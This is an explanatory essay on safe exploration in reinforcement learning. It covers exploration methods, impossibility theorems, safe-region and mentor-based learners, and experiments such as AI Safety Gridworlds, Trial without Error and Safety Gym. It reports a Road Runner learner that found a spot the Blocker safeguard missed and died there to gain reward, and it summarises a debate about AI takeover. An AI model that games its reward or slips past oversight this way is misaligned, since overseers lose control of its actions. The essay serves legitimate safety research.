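# Can an AI safely learn by trial and error? The safe exploration problem

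## The idea that an AI can learn by trial and error, and the reply to it

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn about its surroundings without doing unacceptable harm in the process. It arises in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Such a program has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Most bad results waste a little time, but a few, such as a crashed helicopter, are beyond repair. Engineers had already written a good deal about this problem before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

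Many people who hear of the safe exploration problem doubt that it is one, because they expect a machine to learn from its mistakes as people do. This view has good support. Children learn to walk by falling over. *Exploration vs exploitation*, an explainer from the IET, a British engineering institution, compares reinforcement learning to teaching a dog a trick. The dog tries something, gets a treat or doesn't, and after enough repetitions works out what earns the treat. Trial and error has also had famous successes. DeepMind's programs learned to play Atari video games from little more than the picture on the screen and the score. Its Go program AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and, by playing millions of games against itself, became stronger than any human, reaching a level of play that no programmer could have written instructions for.

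The essay *You can't skip exploration* argues that even the best reasoner in the world, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to run experiments to discover anything new. Better reasoning only helps in choosing which experiments to run.

All of that can be true, but toddlers and Atari programs learn in conditions where mistakes do little harm. People rarely mention those conditions when they draw the comparison. A toddler falls a short way onto a carpet, in a room from which a parent has removed the boiling kettle, and an Atari program that loses can start the game again.

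### A program that learns to fly a helicopter

Suppose a program controls a small robot helicopter. Ten times a second, it reads the helicopter's height, speed and tilt and picks one of twenty control settings. Its rule for picking a setting is called its policy. The programmer gives the program a reward for every moment the helicopter spends near a chosen point in the air. At first the policy is useless. The program tries settings, records the reward that follows, and shifts towards the settings that brought more reward.

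A program that learns by trial and error often keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the long-run reward for taking that action in that situation. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes two useful things the program can do. It can exploit what it knows by taking the action with the highest Q. It can also explore by taking another action to improve its estimates, since without exploring it would stick with the first action that earned it any reward.

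When a helicopter crashes in a simulator, the software puts it back on its pad undamaged and the next attempt begins. Learning by trial and error depends heavily on this kind of reset. Microsoft, describing its research platform Project Malmo, noted that reinforcement learning methods need millions of interactions with their environment. A program can go through that many only if the bad ones do no harm. In Atari games, failures may not even affect the score. According to Stanford lecture slides from 2025, the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* earns reward for picking up a key but receives neither reward nor penalty for being killed by a skull.

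A real helicopter can't be reset after a crash. If it breaks, someone has to buy another, and if it kills a bystander, nothing can undo that. A catastrophe, as the word is used here, is any mistake that no later action can repair, even one as small as losing a toy drone in a lake. A trap is a situation that a learner can enter but cannot leave. An environment is ergodic if it has no traps and the learner can get back from any situation to any other. Most video games are ergodic in practice because the player can restart them, but the world outside them mostly isn't.

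### Two ways to explore, and why neither avoids the crash

The simplest exploration method is epsilon-greedy. The programmer picks a small probability, epsilon. At each decision, the program takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a helicopter's program makes ten decisions a second and epsilon is 0.05, so it makes a random choice about every two seconds. The helicopter is hovering low, and one of the twenty settings would tip it into the ground. The chance of picking that setting at random is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, per decision. Over a minute, or 600 decisions, the chance of picking it at least once is 1 − 0.9975⁶⁰⁰, about 78 per cent, even if every non-random choice is sound. A smaller epsilon delays the crash without making exploration any safer. With epsilon at 0.005, the risk takes ten minutes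 to reach 78 per cent, but in that time the program tries only as many random actions as it previously did in one minute. Random choices also take no account of Q, so the program may pick a setting it has already recorded as fatal.

R-max, the other standard method, does not have that last fault. Until the program has tried an action in a given situation a fixed number of times, R-max treats the action as if it led to the highest possible reward. The program therefore seeks out unfamiliar actions, replaces the optimistic guess with an estimate from experience, and then avoids the bad ones. But it has to try the bad actions first. Before it has been tried, the setting that drops the helicopter is rated as highly as any action can be, so an R-max learner will deliberately choose it. If the rule requires five trials before the estimate counts, the helicopter will crash five times.

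An enormous penalty for crashing will discourage a second crash but not the first, because a learner that starts from nothing finds out about the penalty by crashing.

Amodei and colleagues observe that both methods "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". They add that more refined methods could be worse, because some follow one exploratory plan over a long stretch instead of taking single random actions. A tenth of a second of bad control may do a helicopter no harm, since the next decision can correct it, but a helicopter that consistently follows a bad plan will carry it out to the end. Proofs about traps show that the problem is not specific to these algorithms.

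### The reply in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), the post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, called all five problems minor for the time being but important for future systems. The running example was an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

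Amodei and colleagues argue that mistakes in a toy environment such as an Atari game can do only limited harm, because the player just loses some points or takes some damage. In the real world, a badly chosen action may destroy the learner or leave it stuck. They mention helicopters that fly into the ground and industrial control systems that cause serious trouble. More hopefully, they add that it often takes very little knowledge to tell which experiments are dangerous. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about tigers to see that the book is safer.

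The choice in this example is easy because the reader already knows that tigers bite and books do not. A learner that starts with no knowledge has tried neither "buy a tiger" nor "buy a book", so R-max would give them the same score. The Stanford slides similarly note that people know what to do in *Montezuma's Revenge* because they understand what the pictures mean. Anyone who has seen a skull before, for example, recognizes it as a warning. So the child in the original comparison was never learning by trial and error alone, and the difficulty is where a machine would get the other knowledge.

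One answer is for engineers to build in safeguards by hand. They can program the helicopter so that, whenever it gets too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over from the policy and spins the propellers to gain height. Amodei and colleagues grant that this is often enough in real projects, and that it works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the similar example of a factory robot arm that may flail about at random early in training and hit somebody. The remedy is a barrier, or a switch that cuts the power when a person comes near.

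Rules like these do not scale, because each covers only a danger that somebody thought of. A program that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation could fail in very many ways, and Amodei and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone could write a rule for each. Rules also conflict. A helicopter underneath a power line should not climb, so the designers need a second rule for power lines, and a third for a helicopter caught between the line and the ground.

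"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues for a more principled approach and sorts the existing research into six routes. Risk-sensitive methods change what the learner maximises, so that it accounts for the worst case, or for keeping the chance of disaster small, as well as for average reward. Demonstrations from an expert pilot can give the program a decent starting policy, from which it then strays only a little. Simulated exploration moves as many of the mistakes as possible into a simulator and leaves a more cautious policy for real flights, since no simulator captures everything. Bounded exploration lets the program act freely within a region where even the worst action does limited harm or can be recovered from, such as the air well above the ground. If engineers have a backup policy they trust and a model of how the helicopter moves, they can allow any dive that the backup could still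 pull out of. Finally, the program can check risky actions with a human, but it has to recognise which actions are risky, and it may have too many questions, or too little time, for a human to answer.

Five of these six routes use knowledge from outside the learner's own mistakes, supplied by a pilot, a simulator, a map of the safe region, a backup policy or a supervisor. Risk-sensitive methods don't, and this is a weakness. A learner can avoid a rare disaster only if it has some estimate of how likely the disaster is, and it won't get that estimate from a record in which the disaster has never happened. This is no objection to the six routes as engineering, but each supplements trial and error and works only as well as the outside knowledge it relies on.

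Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, brought the argument to a much larger audience on the YouTube channel Computerphile. The nine-minute video came out on 16 June 2017, according to TheTVDB's episode guide entry, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)* (2020), and the language-learning site VoiceTube has a transcript. Miles first grants that the system has to try different things, because it has no other way to find out what works. But he says there are things you don't want it to try "even once". One example in the conversation is a robot that runs over a baby to see what happens. Another is nuclear war, as in the film *WarGames*, where a computer plays through every possible kind of nuclear war, but only in simulation.

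"Even once" is a stricter standard than reinforcement learning ordinarily uses. The usual aim is a good average over many attempts, which can still be reached after one terrible attempt if the others go well. In a later Computerphile talk about Safety Gym, the speaker calls the problem fundamental because exploring means taking actions whose results you don't know. He adds, according to VoiceTube's rough transcript, that standard reinforcement learning systems do huge amounts of unsafe things while learning. Miles also covers the 2016 paper problem by problem on his own channel, with safe exploration in part six.

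### Whether people can learn AI safety by trial and error

A separate claim, easily confused with this one, is that researchers can learn by trial and error how to make AI safe. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether researchers can do this for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks researchers can learn from experiments and failures before then. They already have toy models of alignment failures to study, and standards they cannot yet meet for understanding the insides of AI systems. He worries that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so failure may not force them to solve it until too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder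 and the scientific one only somewhat harder.

Yudkowsky replies in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Nate Soares. He argues that researchers can safely test only AI that is too weak to kill them, and the results must then hold for AI that is strong enough to do so. If they don't, nobody will be left to try again. He compares this to making a co-worker mock dictator of a town whose residents can still throw him out, which reveals little about what he would do with an army.

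Both sides allow for experiments, but they disagree about how well the lessons will apply to more capable AI. Christiano expects training to continue as AI gradually becomes more capable, with no drastic jump. Yudkowsky and Soares think the jump comes when an AI really could take over, even if its capabilities grew gradually up to that point.

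## What mathematics shows about learning when some mistakes are permanent

Epsilon-greedy and R-max are crude methods, but even a cleverer one can't be sure of avoiding permanent mistakes if it learns only from its own trials. The problem that *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls "Heaven or Hell" shows why. A program faces two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the program can't tell beforehand which is which.

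Suppose the program picks the left-hand action with probability p. If Heaven is on the left, the program ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p, and if Heaven is on the right, it ends up in Hell with probability p. At least one of those probabilities is a half or more, so no rule for choosing can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. Adding a third action that is safe but dull doesn't help much, because a program that always takes it avoids Hell but never reaches Heaven.

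Many reinforcement learning theorems show that learners do well, but they don't contradict this puzzle because they assume that no mistake is permanent. Some assume the learner can be reset, and others assume an ergodic environment, one without traps. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, complain that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice.

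A less obvious way around the problem is to redefine regret, the gap between what the learner achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. If the reference policy has to start from wherever the learner has ended up, a learner in Hell has no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead start both from the same place and let them follow separate paths. If Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step and Hell gives 0, a learner that chose Hell then has a regret of T − 1 after T steps, which is close to the maximum.

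### Why a low average error is not enough

Few real choices are as stark as Heaven or Hell. More often, an action carries a small risk that accumulates with repetition. An epsilon-greedy program with epsilon at 0.1 takes about 1,000 random actions in 10,000 steps. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the program survives with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An average of one catastrophe per 10,000 steps may look like a good record, but a single catastrophe ends the run. Over 100,000 steps, the program's chance of survival falls to about 1 in 22,000.

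A learner's average performance can improve while its chance of survival falls. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its average regret per step shrinks to zero. By that standard, a learner that has made 100 mistakes after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million is improving, since its error rate has dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But if each mistake has a 1 per cent chance of being fatal, its chance of surviving that long has dropped from 37 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the chances of getting through each step, instead of adding up scores, to measure the total risk of catastrophe.

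A programmer could make the program explore less over time. If epsilon is 1/t² at step t, the program takes fewer than two random actions on average, ever, so it is very likely to survive but has very little chance of discovering anything. If epsilon is 1/t, the number of random actions grows without limit and the program cannot survive indefinitely. But after a million steps it has taken only about 14 random actions and still has a 98.6 per cent chance of being intact.

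### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a large class of far more sophisticated learners face the same dilemma. Their rewards lie between 0 and 1. An environment is computable if a computer could calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy, which includes almost any environment one could describe, even those with traps. A learner is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its present position. This standard is lenient, because a learner stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

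The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, called No Heaven: no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues use this assumption to show that if a recognisable situation keeps coming up, an asymptotically optimal learner will try every computable plan in that situation infinitely many times (the "Try Everything" lemma).

To see why, suppose the learner tries some plan exactly n times and then never again. Imagine a second environment identical to the real one until the learner tries the plan for the (n + 1)th time, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is also computable, and it fits everything the learner has experienced. One more try there would be worth 1, but the learner never makes it, and by No Heaven it keeps earning less than 1. It is therefore falling short of the best policy in a computable environment, which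 an asymptotically optimal learner can't do forever. So it must try the plan again, and the same argument applies after every further try.

The rest follows from the arithmetic in the previous section. Suppose the learner keeps meeting situations in which some plan would destroy it with probability at least ε (a fixed small risk, unrelated to the epsilon of epsilon-greedy). It will carry out such plans again and again. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows. The only other possibility is that such situations stop arising, in which case Cohen and colleagues call the learner "incapacitated". They reason that anything with real power to act in the world can also destroy itself, and note that mental hospitals treat even a pen as dangerous.

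The term "incapacitated" covers some harmless cases. A chess program counts because it can't destroy itself, though this does it no harm, as Cohen and colleagues accept. A helicopter in a well-padded hangar would count too. The theorem also doesn't limit how long destruction takes. It is certain eventually, but the 1/t example shows that it may take longer than any period an engineer cares about.

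The more important limit is that the theorem covers only asymptotically optimal learners, those guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment. That includes the peculiar environment in the proof, where the millionth leap off a cliff leads to paradise. Ordinary reinforcement learning programs have no such guarantee, and a learner can do without it. For example, a learner that never jumps off cliffs is not asymptotically optimal, because it would never find the paradise in that environment.

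A Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment and acts to maximise expected reward, may also stop exploring for good. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with an even chance that the date never comes and a one in four chance that it has already come. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it, so the learner should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the learner rationally stops trying, even though it may miss the higher reward. Whether such a learner would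 stop before a fatal experiment depends on the probabilities it started with.

Cohen and colleagues also built a program, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee calculates it will gain from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it does whatever looks best on current evidence. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of handing over control goes to zero.

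The paper reports a test of Mentee in a simulated ten-by-ten grid where any square might hold a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal programs, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. The test was small, and the mentor could not be wrong about danger. The paper also acknowledges that its proof shows only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee may still walk into a trap because it wrongly believes that the trap is a good place to go.

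### Staying where return is possible

A program without a mentor can still restrict itself to places it can get back from. Moldovan and Abbeel observe that people do this naturally. A novice with a model helicopter barely lifts it off the ground before putting it down again. For a long time, the novice keeps it low enough to land safely if the motor stops.

To turn this into a rule, the programmer picks a safety level, say 0.98. The program may follow an exploration plan only if it would have at least that probability of getting home if somebody recalled it partway through. The program calculates this probability from its beliefs about its surroundings, so it needs some beliefs to start with. Moldovan and Abbeel don't require certainty, because a sufficiently unlucky series of events can break any machine. In the workshop version of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, they accept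 a low probability of crashing for a helicopter practising aerobatics.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that, under this rule, deciding whether any sufficiently safe plan exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Their program therefore checks a stricter condition that is easier to compute, so it rejects some plans that are safe.

Even so, caution helped a simulated rover learn more about a two-kilometre stretch of Mars. An unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, after reducing its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units. With the safety level set at 0.98, the reduction was 7,680 units, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. At 1.0, the rover could not explore at all. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) note in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* that this kind of guarantee applies to each step separately,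 not to the whole journey. The risks can therefore build up, as they did for the epsilon-greedy program.

### Enlarging a region known to be safe

Turchetta and colleagues start instead from a small region that engineers already know to be safe, and let the program extend it outwards. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, use a faster version of the method. The program may add a new place s to the safe region only if the region already contains some place s′ for which

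l(s′) − L·‖s − s′‖ ≥ h

Here h is the lowest acceptable level of safety, on a scale the engineers choose, which for a rover might be the flatness of the ground. l(s′) is a pessimistic estimate of the safety of s′, the lowest value that is plausible given the measurements. ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two places, and L is the most that safety can change over one unit of distance. The program calculates how safe the new place would be if safety fell as fast as possible along the way, and goes there only if that level would still be acceptable.

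Murali and colleagues' experiments used L = 0.08 per square. With that value, if h is 0.50 and l(s′) is 0.70, a place two squares from s′ scores at least 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54, so it is safe to visit. A place three squares away might score only 0.46, so the program can't visit it yet. Once the program has measured the nearer place and found that it scores well above h, it can apply the rule again from there.

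The method also requires a safe path to each place and a safe path back, so that the program doesn't get stuck. Turchetta and colleagues showed in a simulated crater landscape that avoiding unsafe places and being able to return are both necessary. A rover that avoided steep slopes but didn't check whether it could return got stuck, and one that checked only whether it could return attempted an unsafe slope at the crater's edge. A rover that checked both explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

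Murali and colleagues prove that their program stays safe for its whole run with a probability that the user chooses in advance, which deals with the problem of accumulating risk. However, the program never crosses a dangerous strip, so it will never find a safe and valuable region on the far side. It also needs a safe starting point, a correct value of L and full knowledge of where each action leads.

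The programs researchers test differ slightly from the ones in their proofs. Turchetta and colleagues used a less cautious setting than their theorem requires, and had to tune the program to make its exploration both safe and useful. In Murali and colleagues' own Mars simulation, their program broke no safety limit, but the older method they compared it with broke one, even though it also has a safety proof.

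### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the program ask a mentor what to do. Asking at every step would be safe if the mentor is, but the program would then save the mentor no work. They therefore want the rate of questions to fall towards zero, but they first prove that this is unsafe in general. For any program whose rate of questions falls to zero, there are environments where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the program is almost certain to cause one.

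The proof represents situations as points on a line, cut into many short sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help in the other sections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the program can ask 1,000 questions. It can ask about at most a tenth of the sections, so it has to guess in the rest, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Even if a wrong guess is fatal only 1 time in 40,000 on average, the program's chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000.

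Safety becomes possible again if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. A rule like "do one thing below a certain temperature and another above it" qualifies because a few well-placed questions locate the threshold, while an arbitrary list of 10,000 separate answers does not. For the simple case, Plaut and colleagues give a program that mostly follows the policy it has learned so far. It asks for help whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the program is about to take. The program makes few mistakes because it learns, and asking for help limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, both the program's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and its rate of questions go to zero.

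That result concerned only survival, and the 2024 paper left open whether a program could also earn high reward in a world with traps and no resets. The 2025 paper, also from Plaut and Russell's group at Berkeley, proves that it can. The program's average regret per step and the rate at which it asks questions both approach zero, even if it never meets exactly the same situation twice. This is the strongest positive result of its kind. Heaven or Hell doesn't rule it out, because the mentor can tell the program which action is which.

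The convergence may be extremely slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the rate of questions shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. Leaving constants aside, the bound after a million steps is about 3 per cent with one number and 53 per cent with ten, which are hardly enough to describe a helicopter in flight. With ten numbers, reaching 1 per cent would take 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that a stock of earlier examples could cut the number of questions considerably. The guarantee is also only as good as the mentor, since a program that matches a careless pilot will crash about as often as the pilot does.

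### Whether similar situations call for similar actions

The safe-region method and the mentor method both assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Turchetta and colleagues point out that if safety can change abruptly between neighboring places, no program can be sure that a place it hasn't visited is safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that without the assumption, having a mentor isn't enough, even if the mentor's policy is simple. The assumption also rules out environments like the one in the Try Everything proof, where an action that has failed n times brings endless reward on the next attempt.

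But abrupt changes do happen. For example, a rotor blade is safe a centimetre from a power line but not when it touches the line. Plaut and colleagues compare a 3-millimetre spot on one patient's X-ray with a 3.1-millimetre spot on another's. Normally the two carry much the same risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 millimetres, they say, a better description of the situation would treat the two spots as dissimilar.

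This reply preserves the theorem, but whoever writes the better description must already know where the danger begins. Plaut and colleagues answer that the program can do without the description if it can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Their proof requires it to do so perfectly, though, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is a major unsolved problem.

If safety in the rover example can really change by 0.15 per square instead of the assumed 0.08, the place two squares away might score 0.40, below the limit of 0.50. The program would still calculate 0.54 and drive there.

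## Experiments with learners in games and simulators

In a simulator, researchers can let a learner make thousands of fatal mistakes and count them. In a test of safe exploration, that count matters more than the final score, because a learner that ends up behaving perfectly may have wrecked many simulated robots while learning.

### A robot on an island

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of tiny test worlds built at DeepMind, each meant to isolate one safety problem. In the world for safe exploration, a robot on an island moves one square at a time towards a goal. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The robot isn't waterproof, so if it enters the water it breaks and the attempt ends. The program controlling the robot always has access to the robot's distance from the nearest water, which it could use to keep the robot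 out of the water from the first attempt.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learners, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. The distance reading made no difference because neither algorithm could use it. Rainbow used epsilon-greedy exploration starting with epsilon at 1, so at first all its moves were random.

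These results show that a learner can succeed by the usual standard while destroying a hundred robots, and that a warning is useless to a learner that wasn't designed to act on it. The algorithms' failure isn't evidence that the task is hard, because nobody had designed them to respect a safety limit.

### A person who blocks fatal actions

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check each action the learner proposed in a game. If an action was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the learner received a penalty. The person did this for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down to human speed. Saunders and colleagues then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set it to err on the side of blocking too much. The Blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of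 training, at full speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose events in the games to count as catastrophes. They chose only events that a human overseer could prevent with a last-moment correction, which meant the overseer needed no skill at the game.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Unprotected learner | Person, then Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Over 10,000 | 0 |
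| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | Over 10,000 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | Over 10,000 (about 1 per 200 frames) | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

In Pong and Space Invaders, the learners also became good at the game. The Pong Blocker worked on learners it had never overseen, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

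Road Runner went less well because the learner could score more points by dying. If the player dies at the right moment, the game repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data presumably included too few examples of that position for it to detect the danger, and the death rate climbed almost to that of an unprotected learner. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training examples and trained it again, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20, though not to zero.

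A learner that explores for long enough therefore finds weaknesses in its safeguard, even without intending to. Random variation eventually produces a death that the Blocker misses, and because that death brings reward, training makes such deaths more frequent.

### Why the learner repeated mistakes it had paid for

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler arrangement, in which the learner still received the penalty but nothing blocked its actions after the first phase. It caused far fewer catastrophes than a learner without any oversight, but it kept causing them in all three games, even in Pong and Road Runner, where the penalty was larger than anything it could gain in a whole game.

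In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, a common fault of neural networks. A network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, and each round of training adjusts them to fit recent experience. Once the learner stays out of the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer includes penalties for entering it. Further training gradually degrades what it had learned about the zone, until it enters again, is penalized and relearns to avoid it.

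To check this explanation, they took a learner that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it still tried to enter the zone. With training still running, it tried about 0.012 times per game, or once in 80 games. With training switched off, the rate fell to 0.003, and when they also removed the randomness from its choices, it fell to zero. When they removed the randomness but kept training on, the rate rose to 0.079, so continued learning was the main cause. In the fully trained learner, the probability of choosing the catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

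This is evidence against the idea that a machine needs to make each mistake only once. The Pong learner had made the mistake and been heavily penalized for it, but it still needed the Blocker.

### How much watching harder tasks would need

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human labour with a simple formula:

watching time = time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed as examples

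In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per decision, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples. That comes to a little over four hours of the person's time.

The second number was low only because the learner attempted catastrophes so often at first. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted one about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, a person would have had to watch for 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. Saunders and colleagues estimated that *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the catastrophe was falling off a ledge, would require at least a year of watching, because a learner might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms that have ledges.

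They suggested calling the person only when the learner approaches somewhere unfamiliar, much as the programs with proofs about mentors do. But they noted that the system deciding when to call must never miss a new danger, so the suggestion depends on the same unsolved problem of recognising the unfamiliar.

### Safety Gym and limits on cost

A more common approach gives the learner a budget for harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind OpenAI's Safety Gym, proposed making constrained reinforcement learning the standard way to state the problem. It keeps harm separate from reward and sets a limit on it:

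maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and c_t is the cost, which is 1 if the robot does something unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. T is the last step of an attempt, d is the limit, and E means the average over many attempts. The learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost is at most d.

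The alternative is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues objected that nobody can tell in advance how large the penalty should be. If it is too small, the learner will still take unsafe steps when the reward outweighs the penalty, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. They also rejected the rule that a learner should always be able to return to where it was, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as gluing two parts together, along with bad ones.

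Safety Gym has three simulated robots. Point slides on a flat surface, Car has two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box into place, while avoiding things such as fragile vases, forbidden patches of floor and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter make 18 test environments. The layout changes with every attempt, so a learner can't memorise a safe path.

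Ray and colleagues set the limit, d, at 25 unsafe steps per attempt of 1,000 steps. They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which ignored unsafe steps, with three that took them into account. Two of these, the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, subtract a penalty that grows during training while the learner is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The third, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates each update so that the new policy should stay within the limit. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with PPO's result set to 1.

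| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Rate of unsafe steps over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian learners finished close to the limit and took about a quarter as many unsafe steps, but they lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. CPO kept more of the reward but mostly failed to stay within the limit, contrary to results Achiam and others published in 2017. Doggo was the hardest case. It learned to walk with PPO when unsafe steps carried no penalty, but earned essentially no reward with PPO-Lagrangian.

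### Why an average limit permits the first mistake

A limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 lets a learner take 250,000 unsafe steps in a training run of ten million and still meet the constraint. That may be acceptable if an unsafe step means brushing against a vase, but the limit has to be far lower if it means hitting a pedestrian. Even a limit of d = 0.01 would allow an average of one collision per hundred attempts.

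Setting d to zero formally forbids every collision, but it does nothing to prevent the first one if the learner starts with no knowledge. An enormous penalty for crashing has the same limitation. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard learners with neither a store of past experience nor a model of their surroundings "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". The Pong learner's forgetting is an example.

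Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. He doubts that "preventing accidental mistakes" meaningfully describes a research problem, or at least thinks it has several conflicting definitions. He would generally count the cost limit as part of the learner's objective, written slightly differently. On this view, constrained reinforcement learning is mostly a way of telling a machine what people want, and it concerns exploration only insofar as it restricts what the learner tries from one attempt to the next.

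Someone replied to him that the usual definition makes sense for present-day systems from an engineer's point of view. An engineer trying to train a self-driving car without a single collision knows what a mistake is and can use that knowledge to guide the training, as Saunders and colleagues did by blocking actions. The same person conceded that the definition doesn't suit very powerful AI, because it relies on an engineer who stands outside the whole system and judges it.

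For the experiments described here, the reply seems right. A broken robot is a mistake under any definition, and broken robots can be counted. But Hubinger's point explains why we can learn little about first mistakes from Safety Gym's results. The limit mostly helps state the goal better, and a learner with a perfectly stated goal can still not know where the water is.

### Counting unsafe steps in a row

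An average also doesn't show how the harm was distributed. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, gave the example of two paths past a forbidden area with similar total costs. One path spends eight consecutive steps inside, while the other crosses the edge several times, for at most three steps each time. They argued that the long stay is more harmful and less informative, because the learner finds out more about where the danger begins by crossing its edge.

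Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure that divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an attempt by the attempt's length. It then takes the worst value in each batch and averages these across batches. They calculated the measure separately for each third of training and kept only the worst part of the results.

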